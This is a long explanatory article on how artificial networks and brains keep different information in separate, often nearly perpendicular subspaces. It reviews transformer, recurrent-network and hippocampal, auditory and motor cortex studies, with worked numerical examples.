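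In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in activity. The joint code would have needed about 135 for the same share. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but a network with 480 dimensions gave much the same result. The result also held when each process depended on the output of the processes before it. A factored code still loses nothing there, because given the token, the network can update its estimate for each process separately.

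### Are the subspaces perpendicular?

Any ten linearly independent directions can hold the factored code, even if some are only 30 degrees apart, so using few dimensions doesn't imply that the subspaces are orthogonal. Shai and colleagues therefore examined the subspaces directly. They changed the symbols from one process while holding the other four fixed, and used principal component analysis to find that process's directions.

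By the end of training, the five sets of directions had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined. Matching totals would show only that the subspaces don't share directions, though the paper treats them as a sign of orthogonality. Two lines 10 degrees apart have one dimension each and two together, just as perpendicular lines do.

The paper's other measure does depend on the angles. It averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces, so it is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between one process's two main directions and the other's fell markedly during training. The overlap between weaker directions did not, but those directions carried little of the activity.

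The separation was already present in the vectors that the network assigns to its tokens, before any further processing. These vectors mainly used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately, with two for each choice among three symbols and three for each choice among four.

The theory explains why a network might use fewer dimensions, but not why it should make the subspaces orthogonal. Easier readouts are a plausible reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

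### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues also made the factored code inadequate by replacing some tokens with random ones. The processes still run independently, but a token that contains an unlikely symbol for one process is more likely to be a random replacement, and is therefore weaker evidence about the other four. An ideal predictor has to account for this dependence, which a purely factored code can't do.

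At every noise level, even with half of the tokens replaced at random, the networks' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near ten when 5 percent or fewer of the tokens were random. With more noise, they later expanded into additional dimensions, and the networks' predictions improved. The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when it makes their predictions less accurate.

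The sequence of events fits that conclusion, but there is another possible explanation. Gradient descent often learns the patterns that reduce the loss most before it learns finer ones. If separate estimates for the five processes provide most of the early improvement, a network with no preference for factoring could go through the same stages. The factored codes may also have lasted so long at low noise because abandoning them would have reduced the loss very little.

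The results were weaker in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry their activity forward. A simple recurrent network with 32 units used about ten dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units used about 16. LSTMs, which have gates that control what they store, spread their activity over more dimensions even with 32 units. Linear readouts could still recover all five processes, and even a recurrent network with 256 units was closer to the factored code than to the joint one. The researchers leave open whether the differences come from the architectures or from how they train.

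### Learning many tasks at once

Training a network on many questions about the same situation can also produce a factored code. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) trained networks to locate a hidden point indirectly. In the simplest version, the point has two coordinates, and the network receives a series of noisy measurements of it, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. The network must output which side of each of several lines the point is on.

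They prove that a network that outputs the best possible probabilities must contain an estimate of the point's position. The proof requires at least as many tasks as coordinates, boundaries that together test every direction, and noisy measurements.

The noise makes the network's confidence depend on how far the point is from a line. Without noise, the correct answer is yes or no, however far away the point is. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of four measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network then gives an 84 percent probability that the point is above a line, its estimate of the point's position must be about 0.1 above that line. The distances from two lines that aren't parallel determine the position.

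A linear readout can also approximately recover the position. The function that converts a network's internal score into a probability has nearly the same shape as the one that relates distance to confidence under Gaussian noise, so the scores are close to linear in the distances.

The theorem guarantees perpendicular directions only when there are many more tasks than coordinates and the boundaries are random. Suppose each task's boundary is a line, and a network holds one number per task, equal to the point's signed distance from that line. If two lines are perpendicular to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), increasing the first coordinate by 1 changes the two numbers by (1, 0.6), and increasing the second by 1 changes them by (0, 0.8). These two directions are about 59 degrees apart. Adding a third line, perpendicular to (0.8, −0.6), makes the directions (1, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6), which are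 perpendicular because their dot product is zero.

With many random lines, positive and negative products mostly cancel, for the same reason that random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. But repeating the first two lines many times would leave the angle at 59 degrees. So according to this theorem, the right angles depend on learning a balanced set of tasks, not just on learning many of them.

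The trained recurrent networks fitted the theory well. The researchers trained linear readouts of the point's position on three quadrants of the space and tested them on the fourth. The readouts predicted a median of 96% of the variance in position (r² = 0.96), compared with 97% for readouts trained on all four quadrants. The angle between the readouts for the two coordinates approached 90 degrees as the number of tasks grew, and networks with more nearly perpendicular readouts generalised better. Individual units still responded to both coordinates, so an axis-aligned score would not have detected this structure.

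Noise also helped in practice. Networks trained with more noise were less accurate during training but generalised better to the missing quadrant. A network trained without noise didn't form the same two-dimensional map.

Transformers had nearly perpendicular readouts as soon as there were as many tasks as coordinates, much earlier than the theorem guarantees. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that transformers are particularly suited to separating factors, but their theorem doesn't explain why. They also suggest that the tasks must constrain the representation simultaneously, and that this is why networks trained on one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't disentangle their inputs.

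### Separate subspaces for known and new tasks

A network can also separate what it has learned about familiar tasks from what it infers about a new one. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on data that included sequences of dice rolls. Each sequence came from one die in a fixed set of biased dice, and the network had to infer the bias from the rolls.

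The *task vector* for each die is the network's average activity after a long run of rolls from it, minus the average over all the dice. After a short run, when the die is still uncertain, the activity is approximately a mixture of these vectors, each weighted by the probability of its die given the rolls so far. If die A has a probability of 70 percent and die B has 30 percent, the part of the activity that represents the die is about 0.7 times A's vector plus 0.3 times B's.

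Some new dice can't be modeled as a mixture of known dice. When a sequence came from a die that wasn't in training, the network could often still predict the rolls from statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each number had come up. It held these statistics in a second subspace, nearly orthogonal to the task vectors, which appeared only when the network had trained on enough different tasks.

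The researchers offer a partial explanation. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely, but the task vectors for three dice span at most two dimensions. A network that predicts accurately for all nearby dice can't fit the information it needs into so small a subspace without making its predictions extremely sensitive to tiny changes in activity. Their theorem shows that, to avoid this sensitivity, the activity must move some distance away from the task-vector subspace. Yan and colleagues note that it doesn't have to move at a right angle.

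Chance may account for much of the rest. The dice networks had 128 dimensions, where two random directions are typically about 85 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.09). If a network stores new information in directions unrelated to the old ones, the new directions will be nearly orthogonal to the old ones by chance.

The structure also depends on the data. In one experiment, researchers hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens. Once a die is known, its earlier rolls don't help predict the next one. The next bracket, however, depends on how much of the string has already appeared, even when the string is known, and no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to determine this. With these data, the usual description in terms of task vectors did not hold.

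### Ordinary language models

In these experiments the researchers know the true factors, but they don't for a model trained on ordinary text. Huang and Hahn therefore searched for subspaces in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, without using labels. Their method rotates the activity and divides the coordinates into groups so that, within each group, every input has activity close to that of another input. This favours groups that vary independently.

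They then tested the subspaces on five cases where earlier research had identified what information the model uses. They replaced the activity in one subspace with its value for a different input and measured the effect on the output. If one subspace holds the information, nearly all of the effect should come from replacing that one. They scored this from 0, when all subspaces have equal effects, to near 1, when one subspace has almost all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for randomly rotated subspaces of the same sizes.

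This is good evidence that GPT-2 represents some kinds of information in limited parts of its activity. It doesn't show whether those parts are orthogonal, because the method returns orthogonal subspaces whatever the true angles are.

### Fractured and entangled representations

A network can perform well without having an orderly representation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair evolved over many generations as people on a website chose images they found interesting. The other learned by gradient descent to reproduce the final image.

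The evolved and trained networks produced nearly identical images but represented them differently. The evolved networks tended to build an image from meaningful parts, so changing a single weight might open a skull's mouth without affecting the rest of its face. In the trained networks, similar changes usually distorted the whole image. The researchers call the trained networks' representations *fractured*, because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it may limit these models' ability to generalise and keep learning.

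Their comparison shows that gradient descent can find a disorderly solution even when an orderly one exists. However, a network trained to draw a single image of a skull gets no examples with the mouth open, so its training doesn't reward separate control of the mouth. By contrast, the networks that tracked five processes or located a hidden point trained on data in which the factors varied in many combinations. Changing one weight at a time can also miss a factor whose direction is spread over many units.

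Text is somewhere between these extremes. Many factors vary in text, but some combinations of them are common and others almost never occur. A language model may therefore separate the factors that often vary independently and leave others entangled. If so, we couldn't reliably generalize from either the orderly or the disorderly laboratory networks to the whole model.

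## How brains turn a sensation into a memory along a different axis

Brains also separate information without an explicit penalty on the angles between representations, and they have to do it while new input keeps arriving. Libby and Buschman recorded from the auditory cortex of mice to learn why hearing a new chord doesn't erase the memory of earlier ones.

### Two axes for the same chord

The researchers implanted electrodes in seven mice and played each one 1,500 four-chord sequences a day for four days. Each sequence began with the chords AB or XY, continued with C, C′ or a mixture of the two, and ended with D. The third chord was the usual one (C after AB, C′ after XY) in 68 percent of sequences, the unusual one in 20 percent, and a mixture in 12 percent. Because C and C′ were equally common overall, a mouse could predict the third chord only from the first two. The mice had no task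 except to listen.

Classifiers trained on the recordings gave three axes:

| Axis | Chords it separates | Activity used, from the start of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First-chord sensory axis | A and X | 10–110 ms, during the first chord |
| Third-chord sensory axis | C and C′ | 360–460 ms, during the third chord |
| Memory axis | A and X | 360–460 ms, during the third chord |

Over the four days, the angle between the two sensory axes fell from 94 to 77 degrees. Hearing A increasingly moved the activity towards C as well, effectively predicting the chord that usually followed. By the fourth day, this predictive response was almost as strong as the response to the third chord itself.

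The overlap also let a later chord change the sensory code for the first one, because C moved the activity towards A. If a mouse heard X and Y and then, unexpectedly, C, the first-chord sensory axis came to indicate A, the wrong chord. In standardised units, where positive values indicate the correct chord and negative values the wrong one, the reading was about 0.3 while the first chord was playing. During an unexpected third chord, it was close to zero on the first day and −0.16 on the fourth. A surprising chord overwrote the sensory code more thoroughly as the mice learned more about the sequences.

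Readings on the memory axis were still correct. On the first day, the first chord produced an average reading of 0.37 on its sensory axis and 0.05 on the memory axis. During the third chord, the sensory reading was 0.05 and the memory reading was 0.24. The memory reading overtook the sensory one about 250 milliseconds into the sequence on the first day and about 190 milliseconds in on the fourth. On individual trials, a strong sensory reading tended to precede a strong memory reading, as expected if the sensory code turns into the memory code. On the fourth day, the memory axis was at 94 degrees to the third-chord sensory axis.

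### How much of this the method builds in

Some of the memory axis's resistance to the third chord comes from how Libby and Buschman found it. They trained the memory classifier on balanced sequences, so it did best by ignoring the difference between C and C′. They trained the sensory classifier on activity from before the third chord began, so it could not learn to ignore that difference. The comparison between the two codes therefore favours the memory axis.

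Another of their analyses makes the angle less convincing. They played C and C′ alone, outside the sequences, and used the responses to define a new axis for these chords. On the fourth day this axis was at 83 degrees to both the first-chord sensory axis and the memory axis, with standard errors of four to five degrees, so by this measure the memory axis was no further from the axis for the incoming chord than the sensory axis was.

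The memory may also be of the second chord. B always followed A and Y always followed X, so a classifier that separates the two kinds of sequence during the third chord could be using a trace of B or Y.

The evidence for the change of direction itself is stronger. The researchers tested every classifier on trials it hadn't trained on. The sensory readout barely worked during the third chord, and the memory readout barely worked during the first, even though information about how the sequence began was present during both chords.

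### Stable and switching neurons

Libby and Buschman followed each neuron's preference for A or X through the sequence. They used an algorithm that groups similar time courses to sort their 522 neurons into 355 *stable* ones, which kept their preference, and 167 *switching* ones, which reversed it. Both groups contributed to both axes, which ruled out the possibility that the axes came from two separate groups of neurons, one for sensations and one for memories.

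Two neurons, one of each kind, are enough to see how this turns the code. Suppose both average 10 pulses per second and both initially prefer A:

| Sequence | During the first chord (stable, switching) | Later (stable, switching) |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | 12, 12 | 12, 8 |
| Begins with X | 8, 8 | 8, 12 |

The difference between A and X is (4, 4) at first and (4, −4) later. The dot product of these two vectors is 16 − 16 = 0, so the code has turned by 90 degrees. Adding the two neurons' rates separates A from X during the first chord (24 against 16), but later both sums are 20. Subtracting the switching neuron's rate from the stable neuron's gives zero for both A and X at first, then 4 for A and −4 for X later.

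Now suppose C arrives unexpectedly after X. Because the mouse associates C with A, C raises both neurons' firing rates by, say, 3, from (8, 12) to (11, 15). The sum rises from 20 to 26, which wrongly indicates A, but the difference stays at −4, which correctly indicates X.

The angle is 90 degrees only if the two neurons cancel exactly. With 355 stable and 167 switching neurons of equal strength, the cosine would be (355 − 167)/522 = 0.36, an angle of 69 degrees. The imbalance is greater among neurons with a statistically significant preference. By that criterion, 40 percent of all the neurons were stable and 13 percent were switching. The rest of the turn must come from differences within each group and from noise in the estimated weights, which pushes measured angles towards 90 degrees.

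Some switching may also have a simpler cause, the pitch of the chords. One opening pair of chords rose in pitch and the other fell, so a neuron that responds more to low notes might respond more to A than to X and then more to Y than to B. Libby and Buschman found more stable and switching neurons than independent preferences for successive chords would produce. But that comparison doesn't rule out pitch as a cause, because pitch could link those preferences.

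Libby and Buschman also modelled the arrangement and found that it needed fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives, according to Quanta Magazine. The two-neuron example suggests why it saves neurons. The sum differs by 8 between A and X and contains the noise of both neurons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is √2 times that of either neuron alone. If separate neurons carried the sensation and the memory, matching that ratio would take two neurons for each, or four in total. If neurons changed their preferences at random, the code would also turn by roughly 90 degrees, but less reliably when there are few neurons.

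### Preparing a movement without making it

A related problem arises in motor cortex, which has to prepare a movement without starting it. When a monkey knows where it will reach but has to wait for a signal, its motor cortex is strongly active while its arm stays still. Yet some of the same neurons help drive the muscles once the reach begins.

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of the changes in two neurons' firing rates from rest. Preparing one reach changes the rates by (3, −3), and preparing another changes them by (−3, 3). The sum is zero both times, so the muscle receives no command, although the two plans are easy to tell apart. When the changes become (3, 3), the sum is 6 and the muscle contracts. Bayones and colleagues credit Kaufman and colleagues (2014) and Elsayed and colleagues (2016) with this account of how a plan can form without premature movement.

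Elsayed and colleagues found that the subspaces for preparation and movement are nearly orthogonal, which is more separation than is needed to keep the arm still. Preparatory activity has to avoid only the directions that drive the muscles, and these may be few. It could share other directions with movement activity without moving the arm. The separation may be wider because activity in the movement subspace would set off the rest of the reach, but measuring the angle alone doesn't test this.

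The plan must eventually influence the movement. In mice that waited for a cue before licking, Inagaki, Chen and colleagues traced the switch from planning to movement to a signal that travels from the midbrain through the thalamus to motor cortex. The separation between plan and movement is therefore temporary, and this pathway controls when it ends.

### A different kind of rotation

In the chord experiment, "rotation" means that the direction separating A from X changes over time. Neuroscientists also use the word for activity that itself travels in a circle. In 2012 Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues reported this in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys. In certain planes of the activity space, the activity starts at a point set by the preparation for the reach and then circles for about one to one and a half turns.

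The two-neuron example shows how the two meanings of rotation differ. Measured from the average of (10, 10), the activity for A goes from (2, 2) to (2, −2), a quarter-turn clockwise. The activity for X goes from (−2, −2) to (−2, 2), also a quarter-turn clockwise. If both follow an arc, the activity rotates in Churchland's sense too. But if the switching neuron changes at a steady rate while the stable one stays constant, the activity for A follows a straight line through (2, 0), and the code ends up at the same right angle without any circular motion. Conversely, circular motion during a reach doesn't imply that anything is protecting a memory.

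Circles are also easy to find in recordings. If two neurons have the same rising and falling response, but one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, their activities are cos *t* and sin *t*, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that a consistent order in which neurons peak is enough to explain the motor-cortex result. In 2024, Lebedev's group attributed this order to travelling waves, in which activity spreads across the cortex and reaches some neurons before others.

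Matt Kaufman, who had worked with Shenoy and Churchland, told the Simons Foundation (2020) that one circular trace would surprise nobody, but he was surprised that the activity for every reach obeyed essentially the same rules. This consistency answers the complaint that researchers merely searched for circles, but a common sequence of peaks could also produce it. If the same sequence were stronger for some reaches and weaker for others, all the traces would turn in the same direction at the same speed.

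In 2017, Elsayed and John Cunningham tested another simple explanation, that the result came from correlations across times, neurons and reaches. They generated artificial recordings that matched the real correlations but were otherwise random. A single rule for how activity changes from moment to moment fitted the real motor-cortex data better than the artificial data, so those correlations alone can't explain the fit. A travelling wave still might, since the artificial data weren't built to contain one. The wave and circuit explanations may also be compatible, because a circuit whose connections make activity rotate could also produce waves across its surface.

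Rotation in Churchland's sense may also help memory. In *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, Ritter and Chadwick (2026) adjusted the connections of simulated networks to preserve a stimulus despite noise while keeping activity low. A two-neuron network first learned to hold its activity steady, then to pass it from one pattern to the next, and finally to rotate it. In a four-neuron network that stored several stimuli, two neurons also switched their preference to the opposite stimulus, much as neurons in the mouse cortex do.

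The editors of *eLife* called Ritter and Chadwick's study useful but its evidence incomplete, partly because the networks were linear. One reviewer doubted that rotation had any advantage over passing activity along a chain, which seemed to preserve the signal about as well. The claimed energy saving is the more distinctive result, but the reviewer found no explanation for it.

### A memory and a plan in the same neurons

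Monkey prefrontal cortex is more complicated than the two-neuron example. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, a monkey saw a target for 0.3 seconds, waited one second, saw a distractor elsewhere, waited another second, and then looked towards where the target had been. A decoder trained on one waiting period failed on the other, so the code for the target had changed.

That could mean the memory rotated. Tang and colleagues proposed instead that the memory stayed where it was and the neurons also began to encode a plan for the eye movement. The distractor's disappearance was the last reliable cue for timing the movement, so it was a natural time to start planning. The remembered and planned locations were always the same, so ordinary regression couldn't separate the two signals. The researchers therefore searched for two signals that shared as little information as possible.

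The resulting subspaces overlapped more than expected by chance, but the signals interfered little, which is possible because a readout can correct for overlap. Using the memory subspace, a decoder identified the target among seven locations 60 percent of the time in the first wait and 40 percent in the second. Decoding accuracy from the planning subspace was 43 percent in the second wait. Guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

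The fall from 60 to 40 percent is still a loss of some kind. The population's average firing rate didn't rise when the plan appeared, so the two signals may have had to share a limited total amount of activity. Tang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model that divides each neuron's activity by the activity of the whole population. Perpendicular subspaces wouldn't prevent this loss, just as they don't in artificial networks that rescale their activity.

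The same two explanations apply to the mice. The memory axis might carry a rotated version of the sensory code or a separate signal that starts later. The correlation between sensory and memory readings on individual trials favours rotation, but a separate signal that depends on the sensory one would also produce it.

### Gates, strong connections and inverted preferences

A circuit can protect a memory without changing its direction at all. Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, simulated networks that had to remember a direction on a circle while a distractor appeared. Networks that had practised only without distractors could remember the direction but failed once a distractor arrived, so protecting a memory takes something more than storing it. The researchers then built four networks by hand, each with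 a single form of protection:

- **Gating:** input reaches the memory neurons through other neurons, which the memory neurons shut down once they hold something.
- **A strong attractor:** connections among the memory neurons are so much stronger than the input that a distractor hardly moves the stored value.
- **Reshuffled preferences:** each neuron prefers one direction in the input and an unrelated one in memory, so the distractor's effect is spread out and weak.
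- **Inverted preferences:** slightly more than half the neurons keep their preference, and the rest reverse it.

All four performed about as well as networks trained on the task. The last is a circular version of stable and switching neurons. If 55 percent of neurons keep their preference and 45 percent reverse it, the distractor's effects on the two groups mostly cancel, leaving 10 percent of the effect it would have if every neuron kept its preference. Training produced a different solution, in which preferences changed by a wide range of angles, as in the reshuffled network.

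Zahorodnii and colleagues compared these models with recordings from MST, an area of monkey cortex that responds to visual motion. Neurons there tended either to keep their preferred direction or to reverse it between seeing a direction and remembering it. A network that combined inversion with a gate matched the activity best. Its distance from the recordings was 0.13 in one dataset, close to the 0.11 that noise alone would produce, and 0.20 in the other.

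Behavioural evidence also supported combining inversion with a gate. In an earlier experiment, monkeys made more errors when a distractor was close to the remembered location than when it was far away. Inversion alone predicted the opposite, and adding a gate corrected the prediction. But that experiment used different monkeys and a different task, and the MST analysis covered only the first stimulus and the delay immediately after it. The analysis therefore found a code that could resist a distractor but did not test whether it does.

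Another way to protect a memory is to store copies in several brain regions. Stanford's *Reliable short term memory depends on dynamic safety switches in brain networks* describes mice that had to remember whether to lick left or right. Several regions store the choice, so if a disturbance corrupts one copy, another region can restore it. This works only if the regions coordinate, because otherwise the corrupted copy could replace the good one. The brain could easily use both redundancy and orthogonal codes.

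### Tests of cause and behaviour

The chord experiment can't show whether mice use the memory axis, because the mice didn't have to do anything with the memory. Other experimenters have used light to silence auditory cortex in mice that had to compare two sounds across a delay. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, performance suffered when the cortex was silenced during the first sound or early in the delay, but not when it was silenced late in the delay. So auditory cortex is needed only briefly, and other areas presumably hold the memory afterward. Libby and Buschman measured their memory code about a quarter of a second after the first chord ended, which may fall within that early period.

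Silencing an area removes both the sensory and memory codes, so it can't test whether the angle between them matters. A better test would excite stable neurons that prefer A while inhibiting switching neurons that initially preferred it. In the two-neuron example, a change of (2, −2) shifts the memory towards A without changing the sensory reading. If a trained mouse then behaved as though it had heard A, that would show that the memory axis has a causal role. Another experiment could test whether the angle protects the memory from new sounds, by making the codes less perpendicular and checking whether new sounds cause more errors.

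More recent recordings extend the pattern to other circuits but don't fill this gap. In 2026 Joaquín Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Nature* that cells in one part of the mouse hippocampus use different firing patterns for signals they receive and signals they send. According to NYU Langone's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems*, this keeps the two kinds of signals separate even though they share many neurons. György Buzsáki, one of the study's senior authors, cautioned in Technology Networks' *A Neural Switchboard Keeps Memories Organized* that results from mice in a controlled setting may not apply in natural environments or to people.

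Degutis and colleagues (*Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*) reanalysed brain scans of people who remembered an image while looking at distractors. The code for the remembered image shifted over time in several visual areas. As a reviewer pointed out, the analysis didn't use the participants' performance, so it can't link the shift to better memory. Kular and Serences (*Memory recall errors reflect interacting sensory and mnemonic representations*) did examine performance, by asking people to recall the orientation of a pattern. They attribute the errors to interactions between what people see and what they remember. If they are right, human visual memory is only partly protected from what people see.

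## How brains separate tasks and options while still generalising between them

Perpendicular codes keep two situations apart, but they also stop a rule learned in one from applying in the other. A monkey that has learned which symbols predict a large reward on the left of a screen shouldn't have to learn them again on the right. If the same direction of activity means "high value" on both sides, the old rule works immediately. But the monkey also has to know which side the better reward is on, so the two sides also need different codes.

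### Four points and one trade-off

Suppose a population of neurons represents the values of two offers, one on the left and one on the right. Each value is high or low, so there are four combinations. A high value on the left adds a unit vector u to the activity, and a low value subtracts it. The value on the right adds or subtracts a unit vector v in the same way. When both offers are present, their contributions add up.

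If u and v are the same, a high offer on the left and a low one on the right give u − v = 0, and swapping the two values also gives 0. The activity shows that one offer is high and the other low, but not which is which. Neuroscientists call the link between a value and its place *binding*, and matching the values to the wrong places is a misbinding error.

If u is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), the two cases give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. But a readout trained on the value of left offers has weights (1, 0), so it gives zero for every offer on the right. If u and v are 60 degrees apart, the same readout gives 0.5 for a high offer on the right and −0.5 for a low one, and the two cases are still distinct.

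The table shows how often each kind of error occurs if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Angle between u and v | The two values get swapped | The left readout misjudges an offer on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 2% |
| 30° | 15% | 4% |
| 45° | 6% | 8% |
| 60° | 2% | 16% |
| 90° | 0.2% | 50% |

A stronger signal relaxes the trade-off. Let u = m + n and v = m − n, where m is what the two directions share and n is how they differ. The swapped cases are then 2n and −2n, so the risk of a swap depends only on n. At 60 degrees, m has length 0.87 and n has length 0.5. Lengthening m to 2 takes more activity and reduces the angle to 28 degrees, but the swap rate stays at 2 percent and the left readout almost never fails on the right. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine how well a code separates two situations.

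### Sorting trees in two gardens

Some pairs of tasks have rules that should not carry over from one to the other. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, asked people to decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. A tree's success depended on how leafy it was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Trees varied over five levels of leafiness and five of branching, and a coloured frame showed which garden each tree was for. Participants had to learn the rules from the points they won or lost. Their accuracy rose from 64 percent before the main training to 88 percent afterwards.

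The researchers trained small neural networks on a simpler version of the task, in which the network had to report a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. They varied the size of the random initial weights. Large initial weights lead to *lazy* learning, in which training mostly adjusts the readout because the hidden layer already spreads the inputs over many random directions. Small initial weights lead to *rich* learning, in which training has to build a hidden layer that suits the task.

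Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks handled noisy inputs better. Rich networks also kept their full accuracy with only three of their six main components, whereas lazy networks needed eight of nine.

In the lazy networks, the activity in each context formed a grid that represented both positions. In the rich networks, training had compressed the irrelevant position, leaving roughly a line for horizontal position in one context and a perpendicular line for vertical position in the other. The two positions are already perpendicular in the grid, and the researchers estimated that the rotation of the axes away from the grid was close to zero in both kinds of network. The rich code therefore differs from the lazy one in suppressing the irrelevant position.

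A network can do this with just two units. In this example, the positions x and y range from −1 to 1. In the first and second contexts respectively, the first unit receives x + 1 and x − 1, and the second receives y − 1 and y + 1. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the activity is (x + 1, 0) in the first context and (0, y + 1) in the second. The activity in each context therefore depends only on the relevant position, and the two tasks use perpendicular axes.

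In this example the axes are perpendicular because each task has its own unit, and the trained networks worked in a similar way. Up to about 60 percent of the hidden units in rich networks responded in only one task. Silencing these units reduced accuracy to about 70 percent, while silencing the units that responded in both tasks did not reduce it.

### Evidence from people and monkeys

Flesch and colleagues then scanned 31 people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They measured how much activity patterns differed between each pair of conditions, and compared the results with the predictions of the grid, the perpendicular code and a parallel code, in which "worth planting" has the same direction in both gardens.

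The perpendicular code fitted best in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. In early visual cortex, the patterns depended mainly on the tree's branches, regardless of which garden the tree was for. People whose brain activity fitted the perpendicular code better also made choices that followed the two correct rules more closely, though the rank correlations were modest, between 0.27 and 0.38 depending on the region.

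Explaining 95 percent of the variance in activity took 15 to 19 components in these regions but only nine in visual cortex. This fits less well with the idea that these regions use a compact code, which should give their activity few dimensions. But two components were enough to detect the perpendicular code, so the others may be noise or activity unrelated to the task.

A parallel code would also have been of little use in the experiment, because the buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" switched sides at random, so the decision never corresponded to a fixed movement. In a deeper network that the researchers trained on the tree images, the middle layers had perpendicular codes and the later layers had parallel ones. A brain could likewise separate the tasks at one stage and merge them at another.

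Flesch and colleagues reanalysed single-neuron recordings from two monkeys that had judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The perpendicular code fitted best in one monkey and a code for only one of the two features in the other. Even in the first monkey, activity early in each trial was more like a grid, and the irrelevant feature faded later.

In December 2022, Flesch and colleagues published a correction because they had swapped the labels "colour" and "motion" in several figures. The scientists who made the original recordings had noticed the discrepancy. The swap doesn't change the angle between the two features' axes, so the result for the first monkey stands. The correction matters more for any claim about which feature dominated in the second monkey.

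### Places that look the same

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, studied a task in which mice had to remember the context, whereas the coloured frame in the tree task stayed visible while people made each judgement. Eleven mice ran through a virtual corridor with two reward zones. A pattern near the start showed whether water would be available at the near zone or the far one. The rest of the corridor looked the same on both types of trial and included four stretches of identical grey wall. In one of these stretches, a mouse could not tell by sight which type of trial it was on or which stretch it was in.

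The researchers recorded about 4,700 hippocampal cells per mouse in a typical session and followed about 4,000 of them from day to day. They measured the correlation between the population's activity at one place and at another. This correlation compares two complete activity patterns, whereas most of the angles discussed so far compare the directions of two factors.

At first, the four grey stretches had fairly similar codes in most mice. By the third session, these codes had moved apart. The codes for the same place on near and far trials then separated, usually first in the stretch before the far reward, then in the stretch before the near one. Over the same days, the mice went from licking everywhere to licking only around the correct zone.

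The codes for the beginning and end of the corridor remained correlated in most mice. This makes sense because once a mouse has collected its reward, it can't know which type of trial comes next until it sees the next pattern. The correlation is also good evidence that the separation depends on the task, since random drift should have separated the codes at the two ends of the corridor as well.

As the population changed, many individual cells that had been active in several grey stretches became active in only one, and a growing share of cells fired on only one of the two trial types.

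### Networks that solved the task without orthogonal codes

Sun and colleagues trained several kinds of artificial network to predict what a mouse would see next in the corridor. Standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers all predicted accurately, but their activity at matching places in the two trial types stayed highly correlated.

A network can predict accurately without orthogonal patterns. Suppose three units have activity (10, 1, 0) before the near reward on near trials and (10, 0, 1) at the same place on far trials. The correlation between these patterns is 0.98, but subtracting the third unit's activity from the second's gives 1 on near trials and −1 on far trials, which is enough to predict correctly. Training therefore doesn't have to remove the large activity that the two patterns share.

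Some networks did develop orthogonal patterns. One was a recurrent network with a softmax function, which makes the units compete for a fixed total of activity. Another was a network of spiking neurons that combined competition with a learning rule based only on the timing of each neuron's inputs and outputs. Competition probably matters because it leaves few units active. If near and far trials activate entirely different units, the dot product of the two patterns is zero. An LSTM also separated the trials when the researchers penalised the correlation directly.

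Only one model separated the places in the same order as the mice did. It was a type of hidden Markov model that starts with many possible hidden states for each thing the mouse can see, and learns which state tends to follow which.

These results can be consistent with the transformers that tracked five hidden processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces, because the transformer measurements covered only the directions in which activity changed with each process. The corridor measurements also include everything that two patterns share. A transformer could therefore have perpendicular directions for its factors and still have highly correlated patterns.

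The mice could also reuse what they had learned. Three of them then learned new pairs of patterns for the near and far rewards, taking about 147 trials per pair, compared with 483 for the original pair. General familiarity with the task probably accounts for some of the faster learning. Hippocampal activity closely matched the old activity for the same type of trial, except near the patterns themselves. The hippocampus kept near and far trials apart while reusing each code with a new cue.

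### A compromise between binding and transfer

The monkeys that chose between two gambles had partly overlapping codes for the values of left and right offers. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) explain why this overlap might be useful in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*. If the effects of value and side on neural activity add up, the responses to the four combinations of value and side form a rectangle, and the value directions for left and right offers are parallel. Departures from the rectangle make the two directions differ.

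In their theory, as in the example with m and n, the rate of misbinding depends only on the size of these departures. Transfer to the other side improves as the rectangle gets longer in the value direction and gets worse as the departures grow. Both kinds of error are rare within a certain range, but that range shrinks with more features or more values per feature.

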